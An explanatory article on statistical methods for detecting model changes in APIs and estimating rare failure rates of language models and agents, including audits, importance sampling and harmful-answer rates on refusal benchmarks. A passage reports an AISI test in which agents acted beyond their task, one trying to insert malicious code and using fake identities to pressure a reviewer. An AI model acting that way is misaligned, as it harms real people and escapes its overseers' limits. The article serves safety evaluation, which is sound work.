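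Regular monitoring requires cheaper tests. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* sends a single letter, "x", and records the log-probabilities of the most likely first tokens. These vary slightly from run to run, so a permutation test compares their averages. On altered copies of five small models, the method did better than the MMD test while using far fewer tokens. Hourly checks would cost an estimated 14 cents a year, compared with $146 for the MMD test. Over more than four months, the method flagged 37 suspected changes across 189 endpoints. None of the providers contacted confirmed a change, so the number of false alarms is unknown. The method also works only where the API returns log-probabilities, and only 23% of the reachable endpoints on the OpenRouter platform did so.

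Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found a way to do without them. They look for prompts on which two first tokens are almost exactly tied, so that the answer varies even at temperature zero. A tiny change to the model breaks the tie, and one token then appears every time. If the split was even, the total variation distance from the original outputs rises from 0 to 0.5. In 23 days of monitoring 53 endpoints, they found eight lasting changes, one of which matched an entry in the provider's public changelog. The method often detects a single step of fine-tuning, which users might never notice, so after a significant result the tester still has to measure whether anything that matters to users also changed.

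Miao and colleagues instead rely on models having different favourite answers. They send an endpoint five simple multiple-choice requests, such as picking a number or colour, 50 times each and compare the answers with 1,000 stored ones per question from a trusted source. They tested all 240 ways of substituting one of 16 models for another. The average p-values were mostly between 0.0001 and 0.001, compared with 0.5 to 0.6 when the model was correct. A check cost less than 5 cents for each of the four models they priced. However, changing the settings could also trigger an alarm even when the model was the same.

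*API-TAIL* (2026) addresses that weakness. Honest providers use different temperatures, truncation rules and default system prompts, so an endpoint can differ from the tester's own copy without deception. A test that compares the endpoint with one reference will raise false alarms, but a threshold loose enough to accept every honest set-up may miss real substitutions. The problem is worst when a provider substitutes a cheaper model for only some requests.

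The *API-TAIL* method runs the claimed model locally and scores how surprising each returned text would be from that model. It then adjusts for the temperature that best fits the whole batch and counts the texts that remain very surprising. Different settings mostly shift all the scores together, while a substitute model adds a few extreme ones. With 200 short answers, 10% of them from a substitute, the method had a power of 0.33 for one claimed model and 0.89 for another. An adapted MMD test had no power. Neither did a rank-based test, which, as *DiFR* (2025) explains, compares one text from the API with about 100 from a local copy for each prompt. All the methods had to tolerate the same range of honest set-ups, which the older tests were not designed to do. *API-TAIL* also misses some substitutions. Under default settings, it never detected a 10% substitution by an earlier release of the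 same model from the developer's own platform.

### Comparing how often one feature appears

Most comparisons concern a particular feature. Suppose a feature appears in 12 of 200 outputs under the old prompt and in 24 of 200 under the new one, with each output from a different prompt. The rates are 6% and 12%, and the standard error of the difference is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.06\times0.94}{200}+\frac{0.12\times0.88}{200}} = 0.028$$

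The difference is 6 points, with a 95% interval from about 0.4 to 11.6. The p-value is 0.036, which is barely significant. A more cautious version of the test, which allows for counts being whole numbers, gives 0.055.

The conclusion changes if this was one of 20 features the tester compared. With 20 independent features and no real differences, there is a 64% chance that at least one p-value falls below 0.05. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which lowers it here to 0.05/20, or 0.0025. To meet that threshold, the feature would have needed to appear in 31 of the 200 new outputs instead of 24. *Holm's method*, which *API-TAIL* uses, is less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next smallest with 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first failure. If 0.036 is the smallest p-value here, it fails the first comparison, so none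 of the differences are significant.

Correcting for 20 comparisons answers the question of which features changed. If the tester only wants to know whether anything changed, the p-values can go into one combined test. Miao and colleagues use the *Cauchy combination test*, which averages a transformed version of the $J$ p-values:

$$T = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\tan\!\left[\pi\left(\tfrac{1}{2}-p_j\right)\right], \qquad p_{\text{combined}} = \frac{1}{2}-\frac{\arctan T}{\pi}$$

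The transformation turns a very small p-value into a huge number, so one strong result can still make the combined p-value small when many others are weak. If one p-value is 0.0001 and the other 19 are 0.5, the combined p-value is 0.002. If the smallest p-value is 0.036 instead, the combined p-value is 0.37.

When someone tests whatever stood out on reading, the number of comparisons is hard to know, because it includes those they made and didn't report. As with a feature proposed by a model, the tester can solve this by testing that one feature on new outputs, at the ordinary threshold of 0.05. If the true rates are 6% and 12%, another 200 outputs per condition would confirm the difference only 56% of the time. To confirm it 80% of the time, the tester needs about 350 per condition.

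### Pairing by prompt

Running both conditions on the same prompts can make the comparison much more precise. Suppose the 200 outputs in each condition answer the same 200 requests. The feature appears under both system prompts for 10 requests, only under the old one for 2 and only under the new one for 14. The totals are still 12 and 24, but the 10 requests that produce the feature either way no longer add noise, and the 95% interval for the difference narrows to between 2.2 and 9.8 points. If the new prompt made no difference, each of the 16 requests with different results would be equally likely to show the feature under either prompt. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 2 would then be 0.004. This p-value is much stronger evidence than the earlier 0.036, but it is still above the corrected threshold of 0.0025.

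How much pairing narrows the interval depends on this overlap. If the feature had appeared under both prompts in only one case, about what chance would produce, pairing would have barely changed the interval.

With several outputs per request, the tester should average them first, take one difference $d_i$ for each of the $m$ requests, and calculate the standard error from those:

$$SE = \frac{s(d)}{\sqrt{m}}$$

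where $s(d)$ is the standard deviation of the differences. A permutation test should likewise swap labels only between outputs for the same request.

### Why rare differences need so many outputs

The number of outputs needed per condition, for 80% power at the 0.05 threshold, is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

For a rate that doubles, it grows quickly as the rate falls.

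| Old rate | New rate | Outputs per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 12% | 350 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,500 |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 235,000 |

To distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 from 2 in 10,000, a tester needs about 235,000 outputs per condition, with about 24 failures expected in one set and 47 in the other. With only 10,000 outputs per condition, the expected counts are one and two, and the worse condition would produce no more failures than the better one in 39% of tests. Using the same prompts in both conditions helps only if prompts that fail in one tend to fail in the other. Even if every prompt that failed in the better condition also failed in the worse one, the tester would still need about 78,000 prompts. These figures assume independent outputs and a grader that makes no mistakes.

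Comparing averages can miss differences in the tails. Suppose a grader scores the severity of each output from 0 to 10. Model A scores 2 on 10% of its outputs and 0 on the rest. Model B scores 2 on 9.5%, 10 on 0.1% and 0 on the rest. Both have a mean of 0.2, but only model B ever produces an output of maximum severity. The total variation distance between their scores is 0.005, so if an output were equally likely to come from either model, the best possible classifier could identify the model from the score only 50.25% of the time. Rewording a prompt can similarly change the chance of a harmful answer without changing the usual one.

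A tester who cares about severe outputs should therefore set a severity threshold in advance and compare the models' *exceedance probabilities*, the chances that an output scores at or above that threshold. With a threshold of 10, the probability is zero for model A and 0.1% for model B.

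## Why rare outputs matter and what counting can show

A 0.1% chance of a severe output is nearly negligible for someone who asks one question. It matters more when a model answers a huge number of requests, when one bad output does a lot of damage, or when a task has so many steps that small error rates add up.

Volume is the simplest case. As Angell, Singhal and colleagues point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, people send language models billions of requests a day. Suppose a model fails once in a million requests and receives a million a day. It will fail once a day on average, and the chance of at least one failure on a given day is

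$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 1-e^{-1} = 0.63$$

Over a week, the chance rises to 99.9%. (A footnote in the paper puts the daily chance at about 1, because it multiplies the rate by the number of requests. That shortcut only works when the result is small.)

The average of one failure a day holds however the failures are spread out, but the 63% chance of at least one failure in a day assumes that they are independent. If a few users run scripts that repeat a bad request, failures might instead arrive in batches of 100, about once every 100 days. The chance of any failure on a given day would then be only about 1%, but a day with failures would have about 100 of them.

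### Severity and the worst outputs

To take severity into account, one can give each output $o$ a loss $L(o)$ and calculate the *expected loss*:

$$\mathbb{E}[L] = \sum_o P(o)\,L(o)$$

Suppose a shop's AI assistant gives the wrong opening hours in 1% of answers, which costs \$1 each time. Once in a million answers, it deletes customer records, which costs \$100,000. On average, the wrong hours cost 1 cent per answer and the deletions cost 10 cents. The deletions are 10,000 times rarer, but they account for most of the expected loss.

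The expected loss can still hide a bad tail, as with models A and B in the previous section. About 10% of each model's outputs score 2 for severity, but model B also scores 10 on 0.1%. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR), a measure from finance, averages only the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \text{VaR}_u\,du$$

Here $\text{VaR}_u$, the *value at risk*, is the loss at the edge of the worst share $u$.

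| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean severity | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Value at risk, worst 1% | 2 | 2 |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 2 | 2.8 |
| CVaR, worst 0.1% | 2 | 10 |

Value at risk misses the difference because it depends only on the score at the edge of the worst 1%, which is 2 for both models. CVaR detects the difference but is hard to estimate. A sample of 1,000 outputs from model B has a 37% chance of containing none that score 10, and the estimated CVaR would then be 2, the same as for model A. Averaging severity scores also assumes that one output with a score of 10 is as bad as five with a score of 2, which is rarely what the scale's author intended.

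### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A small error rate per step can become a large error rate over a whole task. If each step works 99% of the time and every step has to work, an agent completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time ($0.99^{100}$). To complete it 99% of the time, the agent would need each step to work 99.99% of the time. Agents that notice and repair some of their errors don't need steps this reliable. In the first example, repairing half of the errors raises the success rate from 37% to 61%.

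Users also care whether an agent can do the same task again tomorrow. The usual measure is $\text{pass}^k$, which *Beyond pass@1* (2026) defines as the probability that all of $k$ independent attempts at a task succeed. With a success probability of $p$ for one attempt, it equals $p^k$. To estimate it from $n$ attempts with $c$ successes, *WRIT* (2026) uses

$$\widehat{\text{pass}^k} = \binom{c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

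and averages the result over tasks. This is the share of all possible groups of $k$ attempts in which every attempt succeeded. With three successes in four attempts, three of the six possible pairs contain only successes, so the estimate for $k=2$ is 0.50. Squaring the observed success rate would give 0.56, which is too high on average.

In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave models 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing a booking or processing a refund, and ran each task 20 times. A program checked whether the right records, and only those, had changed.

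| Model | Success on one try | Success on all 20 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 look almost equal on a single try, but Astra is far more dependable. They differ in the same way as the patchy and even models described earlier. If Claude Opus 5 had the same 66.5% chance on every task, it would succeed 20 times in a row only 0.03% of the time. It actually does so 47.5% of the time, which means that it nearly always succeeds on about half of the tasks and does much worse on the others. Kimi-K3 has many more tasks that it completes only some of the time. Some of that variation may come from the simulated user, another model whose replies can change from run to run.

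A benchmark that runs each task once can't show whether an agent passes the same task consistently. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), agents passed 24 tasks at least once in five runs, but only 12 of them in all five. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) separates variation between runs from variation between tasks when it interprets $\text{pass}^k$.

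### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, reports both typical and more reliable performance. Its *50% time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts an agent will succeed half of the time. The 80% horizon is the equivalent length for an 80% success rate. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. According to Forecasting Research's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the model's 80% horizon was 3 hours and 6 minutes. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% therefore shortens the horizon by a factor of at least five. The exact factor is unknown because METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

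Many uses need far more than 80% reliability. METR fits a logistic curve to success against the logarithm of task length. If the 50% horizon is 16 hours, extending that curve gives a 99% horizon of about four minutes, though that figure shouldn't be taken seriously. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says the organisation doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly changes between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes. If success rates are almost flat in that range, a tiny error in the curve could move the 99% horizon from 2 minutes to 30.

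An 80% horizon also doesn't mean that every task of that length has an 80% chance of success. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded in every run on about a third, failed in every run on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task only six times, so these results don't show that GPT-5 would always succeed or always fail on a given task. An agent with a 90% chance of success on a task would pass all six runs 53% of the time.

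### What a count can rule out

Six successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate as high as 39%. This follows from asking how high the rate could be before a clean record becomes surprising. If the failure rate is $p$, the chance of no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the upper limit:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

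If a model produces no failures in n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. This approximation is called the *rule of three*, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With no failures in 300 trials, the limit is 1%. A tester who wants to show with the same confidence that the rate is at most one in a million needs about 3 million outputs without a failure.

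If a test of 300 outputs finds no failures, the 1% limit means that a model with a higher failure rate would have failed at least once in more than 95% of such tests. The limit isn't an estimate of the actual rate, which may well be zero.

When there are failures, the *Clopper–Pearson interval* gives exact limits. For $x$ failures in $n$ trials, the lower limit is the failure rate at which $x$ or more failures would occur 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the failure rate at which $x$ or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time. The table shows the limits for 10,000 outputs.

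| Failures in 10,000 | Estimated rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% to 0.037% |
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.00025% to 0.056% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.006% to 0.088% |
| 10 | 0.10% | 0.048% to 0.18% |
| 100 | 1.00% | 0.81% to 1.2% |

(The upper limit in the first row is higher than the 0.03% from the rule of three because it allows a 2.5% chance of a clean record instead of 5%. Angell and colleagues also give the interval for ten failures, but the upper limit in their paper is 0.018%. That is below the estimate itself, so it must be a misprint for 0.18%.)

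The usual formula, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, does not work at these counts. With no failures, it gives an interval of zero width, as if the test had proved that the model never fails. With three failures, its lower limit is negative. The exact interval avoids both problems but is usually somewhat wider than necessary.

The precision of a count depends almost entirely on the number of failures in it. A standard error of 10% of the rate requires about 100 failures, whether the rate is 1% or one in a million. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that measuring a rate of one in 100,000 that precisely would take about 10 million samples. Measuring low rates precisely can be useful because models with similar scores can fail at different rates. In their tests, two models that both scored above 99.9% on variations of a school maths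 problem had failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061%, a factor of 2.4. By the formula in the previous section, a tester would need about 53,000 problems per model to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference by plain counting. Because Kim and colleagues took a majority vote among 16 answers to each problem, that would mean about 840,000 answers per model.

All these limits assume independent outputs and a grader that makes no mistakes, and they apply only to the population that the tester sampled.

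### Unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 agent runs

In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a case that shows how these assumptions can fail. Its *Incident Report* describes a test in which agents tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge with open internet access and the developers' misuse filters switched off. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. In the most serious one, the agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the person reviewing the code. The attempt failed, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

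Ten in 122 is 8.2%, with an exact interval from 4.0% to 14.6%. But the seven models involved behaved very differently. Nine of the ten affected runs involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the other involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Model | Affected runs | Share | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 2.9% | 0.07% to 15% |
| Five other models together | 0 of 44 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% |
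| All | 10 of 122 | 8.2% | 4.0% to 14.6% |

The overall share therefore depends on how many runs each model got. It would probably have been more than twice as high if the test had used only Mythos 5.

Even the intervals for single models are too narrow, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions but describes them as a few connected behaviours, mostly from one agent's sustained effort. If the first agent had solved the challenge in the intended way, some of the later runs might not have included unsanctioned actions either. The ten runs therefore represent an unknown number of independent incidents, which no formula can calculate.

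The runs also shared an unusual situation, and in some of them a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. The test is strong evidence that these models can do this, but the 8.2% rate applies only to this test, and AISI says that it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other contexts.

### Sampling the same request 10,000 times

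A tester can at least make the samples independent when the prompt is fixed. Angell and colleagues took 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public test of whether models refuse, and used them without any tricks for getting around refusals. They sent each request to five small open models and compared one greedy answer with 10,000 answers sampled at temperature 1. A grading model scored every answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and they counted answers that scored 0.75 or more as harmful.

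| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Olmo-3-7B, this is a rise from one request to 56.

The second column doesn't give the share of *answers* that are harmful. If $p(x)$ is the per-prompt probability and $k$ the number of samples, the expected share of requests with at least one harmful answer is

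$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[1-(1-p(x))^k\big]$$

This share can only rise as $k$ grows. Sampling at temperature 1 without truncation gives every possible text some probability above zero, so with enough samples every model would reach 100%. The 74.0% figure therefore means little unless it is reported with $k = 10{,}000$. The ranking of models can also depend on $k$. With few samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but the order reversed after about 1,000 samples.

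The comparison also changes both the decoding method, from greedy decoding to random sampling, and the number of answers, from one to 10,000. Part of the rise would appear even with a single sampled answer. For Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-3-7B, that part is probably small, because the number of requests kept rising as the researchers drew more samples.

Grader error is a more serious rival explanation. The grader judges 10,000 answers per request, so even a very accurate one could raise a false alarm on most requests. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 7,400, about 74% of requests would have at least one flag even if Llama-3.1-8B never wrote anything harmful.

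The results for Olmo-3-7B are evidence against this explanation. The same grader flagged none of that model's answers to 257 of the 313 requests, or about 2.6 million answers. Its false-positive rate on Olmo's answers therefore can't have been much higher than one in 50,000, and at that rate false alarms would have affected only about 18% of Llama-3.1-8B's requests. The argument isn't conclusive, because the false-positive rate may differ between models. A grader is much more likely to misread an answer that warns the user and then discusses the subject in general terms than a one-sentence refusal. One of the paper's examples of a harmful answer, which scored 0.75, first warns that the activity is illegal and then offers general steps, and readers could disagree about whether such an answer helps anyone.

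Angell and colleagues list grader error among their limitations and don't report that people checked the flagged answers. Such a check would take fairly little work, because confirming one harmful answer is enough for each request. For Llama-3.1-8B, that means reading about 230 answers if the grader was right every time, and more if it wasn't. The check should start with the requests that had only one or two flags in 10,000, since these are the most doubtful.

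The experiment supports the claim that refusals by these models often have exceptions, but the exact percentages depend on an unchecked grader. All five models are small and ran without the extra filters that many commercial services add, so the figures shouldn't be applied to those services.

### Looking for failures nobody has named

Researchers can count a feature of outputs only after they have chosen to look for it. Nobody at AISI was counting fake identities when the test began. The institute discovered the problem because its security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff then reviewed all the runs using automated scans and expert reading.

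A tester can also look for surprises deliberately, for example by reading the outputs with the highest average distance from the others, the longest outputs or those with the most tool calls. Suppose 10 of 10,000 outputs contain some unknown failure, and the tester has time to read 200. A random 200 would have an 18% chance of including at least one failure. If each failure had a 50% chance of ranking among the 200 strangest outputs, the tester would almost certainly find at least one by reading those instead. But this only helps if the failure looks strange. A confident false claim in the model's usual style would rank with the ordinary answers.

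Clustering helps testers find failures that repeat. A program groups the outputs by their embeddings, and the tester reads a few from every group, including the smallest. A dozen answers that all invent the same refund policy might form their own group, and the tester would see it even though it makes up only 0.12% of the sample. Clustering doesn't help with a failure that occurs only once, because a single output doesn't form a group.

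Both methods only work on existing outputs, whereas *automated audits* create new ones. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in 2025, has one model audit another, the target. The auditor receives a short instruction about what to explore, plays the user over many turns and makes up the results of the target's tool calls. It can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. Another model then scores the transcripts on a list of concerns. Bloom, which Anthropic released later that year, starts from a description of one behaviour, writes many scenarios meant to bring it out and measures how often it appears.

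Bloom is therefore best for following up a failure that someone has already described. Petri can uncover an unexpected failure, but if the scoring list has no category for it, someone has to notice it in the transcript. The company that tested its food-ordering agent had the same problem when its grader categorised faulty baskets under "brand voice".

A developer who has an older version of the model can also *amplify* whatever the latest training changed. At each step, the program takes the logits $u$ of both versions and exaggerates the difference:

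$$u_{\text{amplified}} = u_{\text{new}} + \alpha\,(u_{\text{new}} - u_{\text{old}})$$

The amplified model gives each token a probability proportional to $p_{\text{new}}\,(p_{\text{new}}/p_{\text{old}})^\alpha$, where $p_{\text{old}}$ and $p_{\text{new}}$ are the token's probabilities before and after training. Suppose training raised the probability of the first word of a bad answer from one in a million to one in 10,000. With $\alpha = 1$, the amplified model picks that word about 1% of the time, so a few hundred samples will probably be enough to see it. The method can't find a failure that was equally likely before training. If $\alpha$ is too large, the amplified text may resemble nothing the model would write before or after training, so the developer has to check what the real model does.

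### Why a search gives no rate

Searching for failures is often worthwhile because they tend to cluster. Kim and colleagues changed the names and numbers in a maths problem about juggling balls and found that 82% of the failures by the model gpt-oss-20b occurred when one of the fractions was 2/7. A tester who came across one of these failures and changed one number at a time would soon find the pattern.

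One confirmed failure proves that the model can fail in that way, and no number of good answers can undo that proof. But it doesn't show how often users will see the failure. For a prompt $x$ that makes up a share $\mathcal{D}(x)$ of real requests, the finding shows only that the population rate $R$ satisfies

$$R \ge \mathcal{D}(x)\,p(x)$$

Suppose the model fails on 80% of its attempts at some prompt. If one request in 1,000 is like that prompt, the failure affects at least 0.08% of all requests. If only one in a billion is, such requests add less than one failure per billion. The search gives the same result in both cases, because the tester chose the prompt regardless of how often users send similar ones.

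The same problem affects the percentages that audits report. If an auditor finds failures in 50 of 1,000 conversations, 5% is the failure rate for the kind of conversations that auditor writes. An auditor that learns from its successes will probably find more failures in the next 1,000, even if the model hasn't changed. The percentages can still be useful for comparing two models on identical scenarios.

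A search that finds no failures doesn't give an upper limit on the failure rate either. The rule of three applies to random draws from the population of interest, and 300 conversations written by an auditor are not a random sample of what customers type. They may test the model much harder than ordinary use does, in which case finding no failures is reassuring. But they may also miss the one kind of request that causes the failure.

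To estimate how often the failure occurs, the tester has to define it, check that a grader can recognise it, and count the cases in a fresh random sample of ordinary requests. If 30,000 such requests produce no failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about one in 10,000 on the rate in ordinary use, even though the search has already shown that the failure exists.

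## Estimating probabilities too small to count

Measuring a failure rate of one in a million precisely by counting takes about 100 million outputs, nearly all of them ordinary answers. Rare-event methods need far fewer outputs because they make the rare event happen often, then calculate its original probability. Engineers and physicists used these methods long before language models existed.

How to do this depends on where the rarity comes from. For a model like the even one, which can fail on any prompt, the tester fixes a prompt $x$ and estimates its per-prompt probability $p(x)$. For one like the patchy model, the tester usually fixes the output instead, by taking the greedy answer $M(x)$, and estimates how often a prompt from the population $\mathcal{D}$ leads to a bad one:

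$$\Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[B(M(x)) = 1\big]$$

To make failures common, the tester has to change the model's token probabilities when the prompt is fixed, or the mix of prompts when the output is fixed.

### Importance sampling for a fixed prompt

*Importance sampling* draws outputs from an altered distribution $Q$, in which the event is common, and corrects for the alteration afterwards. Let $P(o)$ be the probability of output $o$ under the original model. Multiplying and dividing by $Q(o)$ gives

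$$p(x) = \sum_o P(o)\,B(o) = \sum_o Q(o)\,\frac{P(o)}{Q(o)}\,B(o) = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim Q}\big[w(o)\,B(o)\big], \qquad w(o) = \frac{P(o)}{Q(o)}$$

The tester samples $k$ outputs from $Q$, gives each harmful one the weight $w(o)$ and each harmless one zero, and averages these values. This estimate is correct on average as long as $Q$ can produce every harmful output that the original model can.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer with a probability of 0.0001, and an altered copy gives one 20% of the time. In 500 draws, the original model would give 0.05 harmful answers on average, and 95% of such tests would find none. The altered model would give about 100. If each has a weight of 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005, the estimate is 100 × 0.0005 / 500 = 0.0001, with a standard error of about 9% of that value. Sampling the original model directly would take 1.25 million draws to be equally precise.

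To calculate a weight, the tester multiplies together the probabilities of all the text's tokens under each model, then divides one product by the other. Outsiders can rarely do this for a commercial service. The method in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* also requires the model's internal parameters, which Angell and colleagues use to make the altered copy.

The ideal altered model would write only harmful answers, in the same proportions as the original does. Every weight would then equal $p(x)$, so a single draw would give its exact value. Building this model requires already knowing $p(x)$, but an altered model can come close if it writes the same harmful answers as the original, only more often. It may be of little use if its harmful answers are different from the original's.

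### Uneven weights and missed kinds of failure

The variance of the estimate depends on how much the weights differ:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{1}{k}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{o \sim Q}\big[w(o)^2 B(o)\big] - p(x)^2\Big)$$

Suppose the original model's harmful answers are half lists and half stories, each type with a probability of 0.00005. The altered model writes a harmful list 19.9% of the time and a harmful story 0.1% of the time. A list then has a weight of about 0.00025, and a story has a weight of 0.05, 199 times as much. With 500 draws, the results are as follows.

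| Harmful stories in the sample | Chance | Typical estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 0.00005 |
| 1 | 30% | 0.00015 |
| 2 or more | 9% | 0.00025 or more |

The estimates average 0.0001, which is right, but most tests report half the true value.

A common check is the *effective sample size*, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, which gives the number of equally weighted cases that would be as informative. For 99 lists and one story, it is about 2, which clearly shows that one text dominates the result. For 100 lists and no stories, it is 100, the highest possible score, even though the sample has missed the stories, which are half of the problem. If the altered model never writes harmful stories, even an unlimited number of draws will leave the estimate at 0.00005.

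Weights also vary more for longer texts. If the two models' token probabilities differ by 1% in the same direction at each of 200 steps, the weight changes by a factor of about 7.

### How accurate the estimates were

Angell and colleagues tested the method on the 313 harmful requests and five small models from their repeated-sampling experiment. They drew 1,000 answers per request from an altered copy of each model and compared the weighted estimates with counts from 10,000 direct samples. Most estimates were close to the counts. They conclude that importance sampling needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and that 500 draws are enough for probabilities of around one in 10,000.

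They also asked two of the models harmless questions that invite either sycophancy or made-up facts, with 20 questions for each. One was about the mating habits of the Pacific Tree Octopus, which doesn't exist. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size. As the theory predicts, its advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer behaviour.

The comparison can't confirm the smallest estimates, because it leaves out every request for which 10,000 direct samples contained no harmful answer. At a true probability of one in 10,000, that would exclude 37% of requests, and the rest would average 1.6 harmful answers each, compared with 1 across all requests. At one in a million, it would exclude 99%. Some published estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, and nothing in the study checks them. The weighted estimates and the direct counts also rely on the same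 grader, so their agreement doesn't show that the grader is right.

### Rewording a request

Because their estimates took less compute, Angell and colleagues could examine how much the wording of a request matters. They had another model, Grok-3, write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests, without any tricks for getting around refusals. The estimated probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimate was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the riskiest rewording.

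The one-in-a-million figure depends entirely on importance sampling, so it could be much too low if the altered model missed some kind of harmful answer. The high estimates have better support because, for 100 of the requests, the researchers took the rewording with the highest estimate and drew 100 answers directly from the original model.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, original wording | Requests with a harmful answer, riskiest rewording |
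|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

The highest of 25 noisy estimates tends to be too high, but these direct samples don't have that error. The table compares one wording with the worst of 25, so it shows how widely the risk varies across wordings, not that rewording raises it on average.

Some of the variation may also come from changes in meaning. In one original request, a customer wants to dispute a card payment to trick a shop into giving a refund. The rewording leaves out the trick, which makes it easier for a model to agree. Angell and colleagues describe the rewordings as generally equivalent, but they don't report how many change the meaning like this.

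A probability measured for one wording of a request doesn't describe the request in general, so a tester studying how a model handles that request should sample several wordings and treat them as a cluster. Angell and colleagues also use such estimates to forecast the worst prompt in a larger set.

### Sampling with a Markov chain

Dorman and colleagues (2026), whose work Angell and colleagues describe, avoid building an altered model by using *Markov chain Monte Carlo*, which moves from text to text in a long random walk. At each step, the program proposes a new text based on the current one and accepts it with a probability chosen so that, in the long run, each text appears in proportion to its original probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the grader's score. For example, if this product is half as large for the proposed text as for the current one, and the proposal is equally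 likely in both directions, the program accepts the move half of the time. High-scoring texts therefore appear far more often than in direct sampling, and the tester can divide out the factor to recover the original proportions.

The texts in a chain resemble their neighbours, so 1,000 steps give less information than 1,000 independent samples. A chain can also stay among one kind of failure for a long time and miss the others, as an altered model can. Dorman and colleagues tested the method on the readability of children's stories from a very small model, so their experiments don't show how well it would estimate the probability of rare harmful answers.

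### Searching for prompts or extrapolating from inside the model

For rare prompts, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* set up an early benchmark in 2024, under the name *low probability estimation*. Wu and Hilton used tiny models with one, two or four layers and prompts made of random tokens, such as strings of hexadecimal characters. The rare event was that a particular token became the model's top choice for the next token. They ran about 4.3 billion random prompts per model and type of prompt to measure the true probabilities, and chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method was then allowed only 65,536 runs of the model, usually too few for direct sampling to see the event even once. (At one in a billion, even 4.3 billion prompts contain only about four cases, so these "true" values can easily be wrong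 by half.)

Two of the methods apply importance sampling to the prompts. They search for input tokens that make the target token more likely, draw prompts containing more of them, and weight the results to correct for the oversampling. One method treats each position in the prompt separately. The other uses a Markov chain, which can also find tokens that make the target more likely only in combination.

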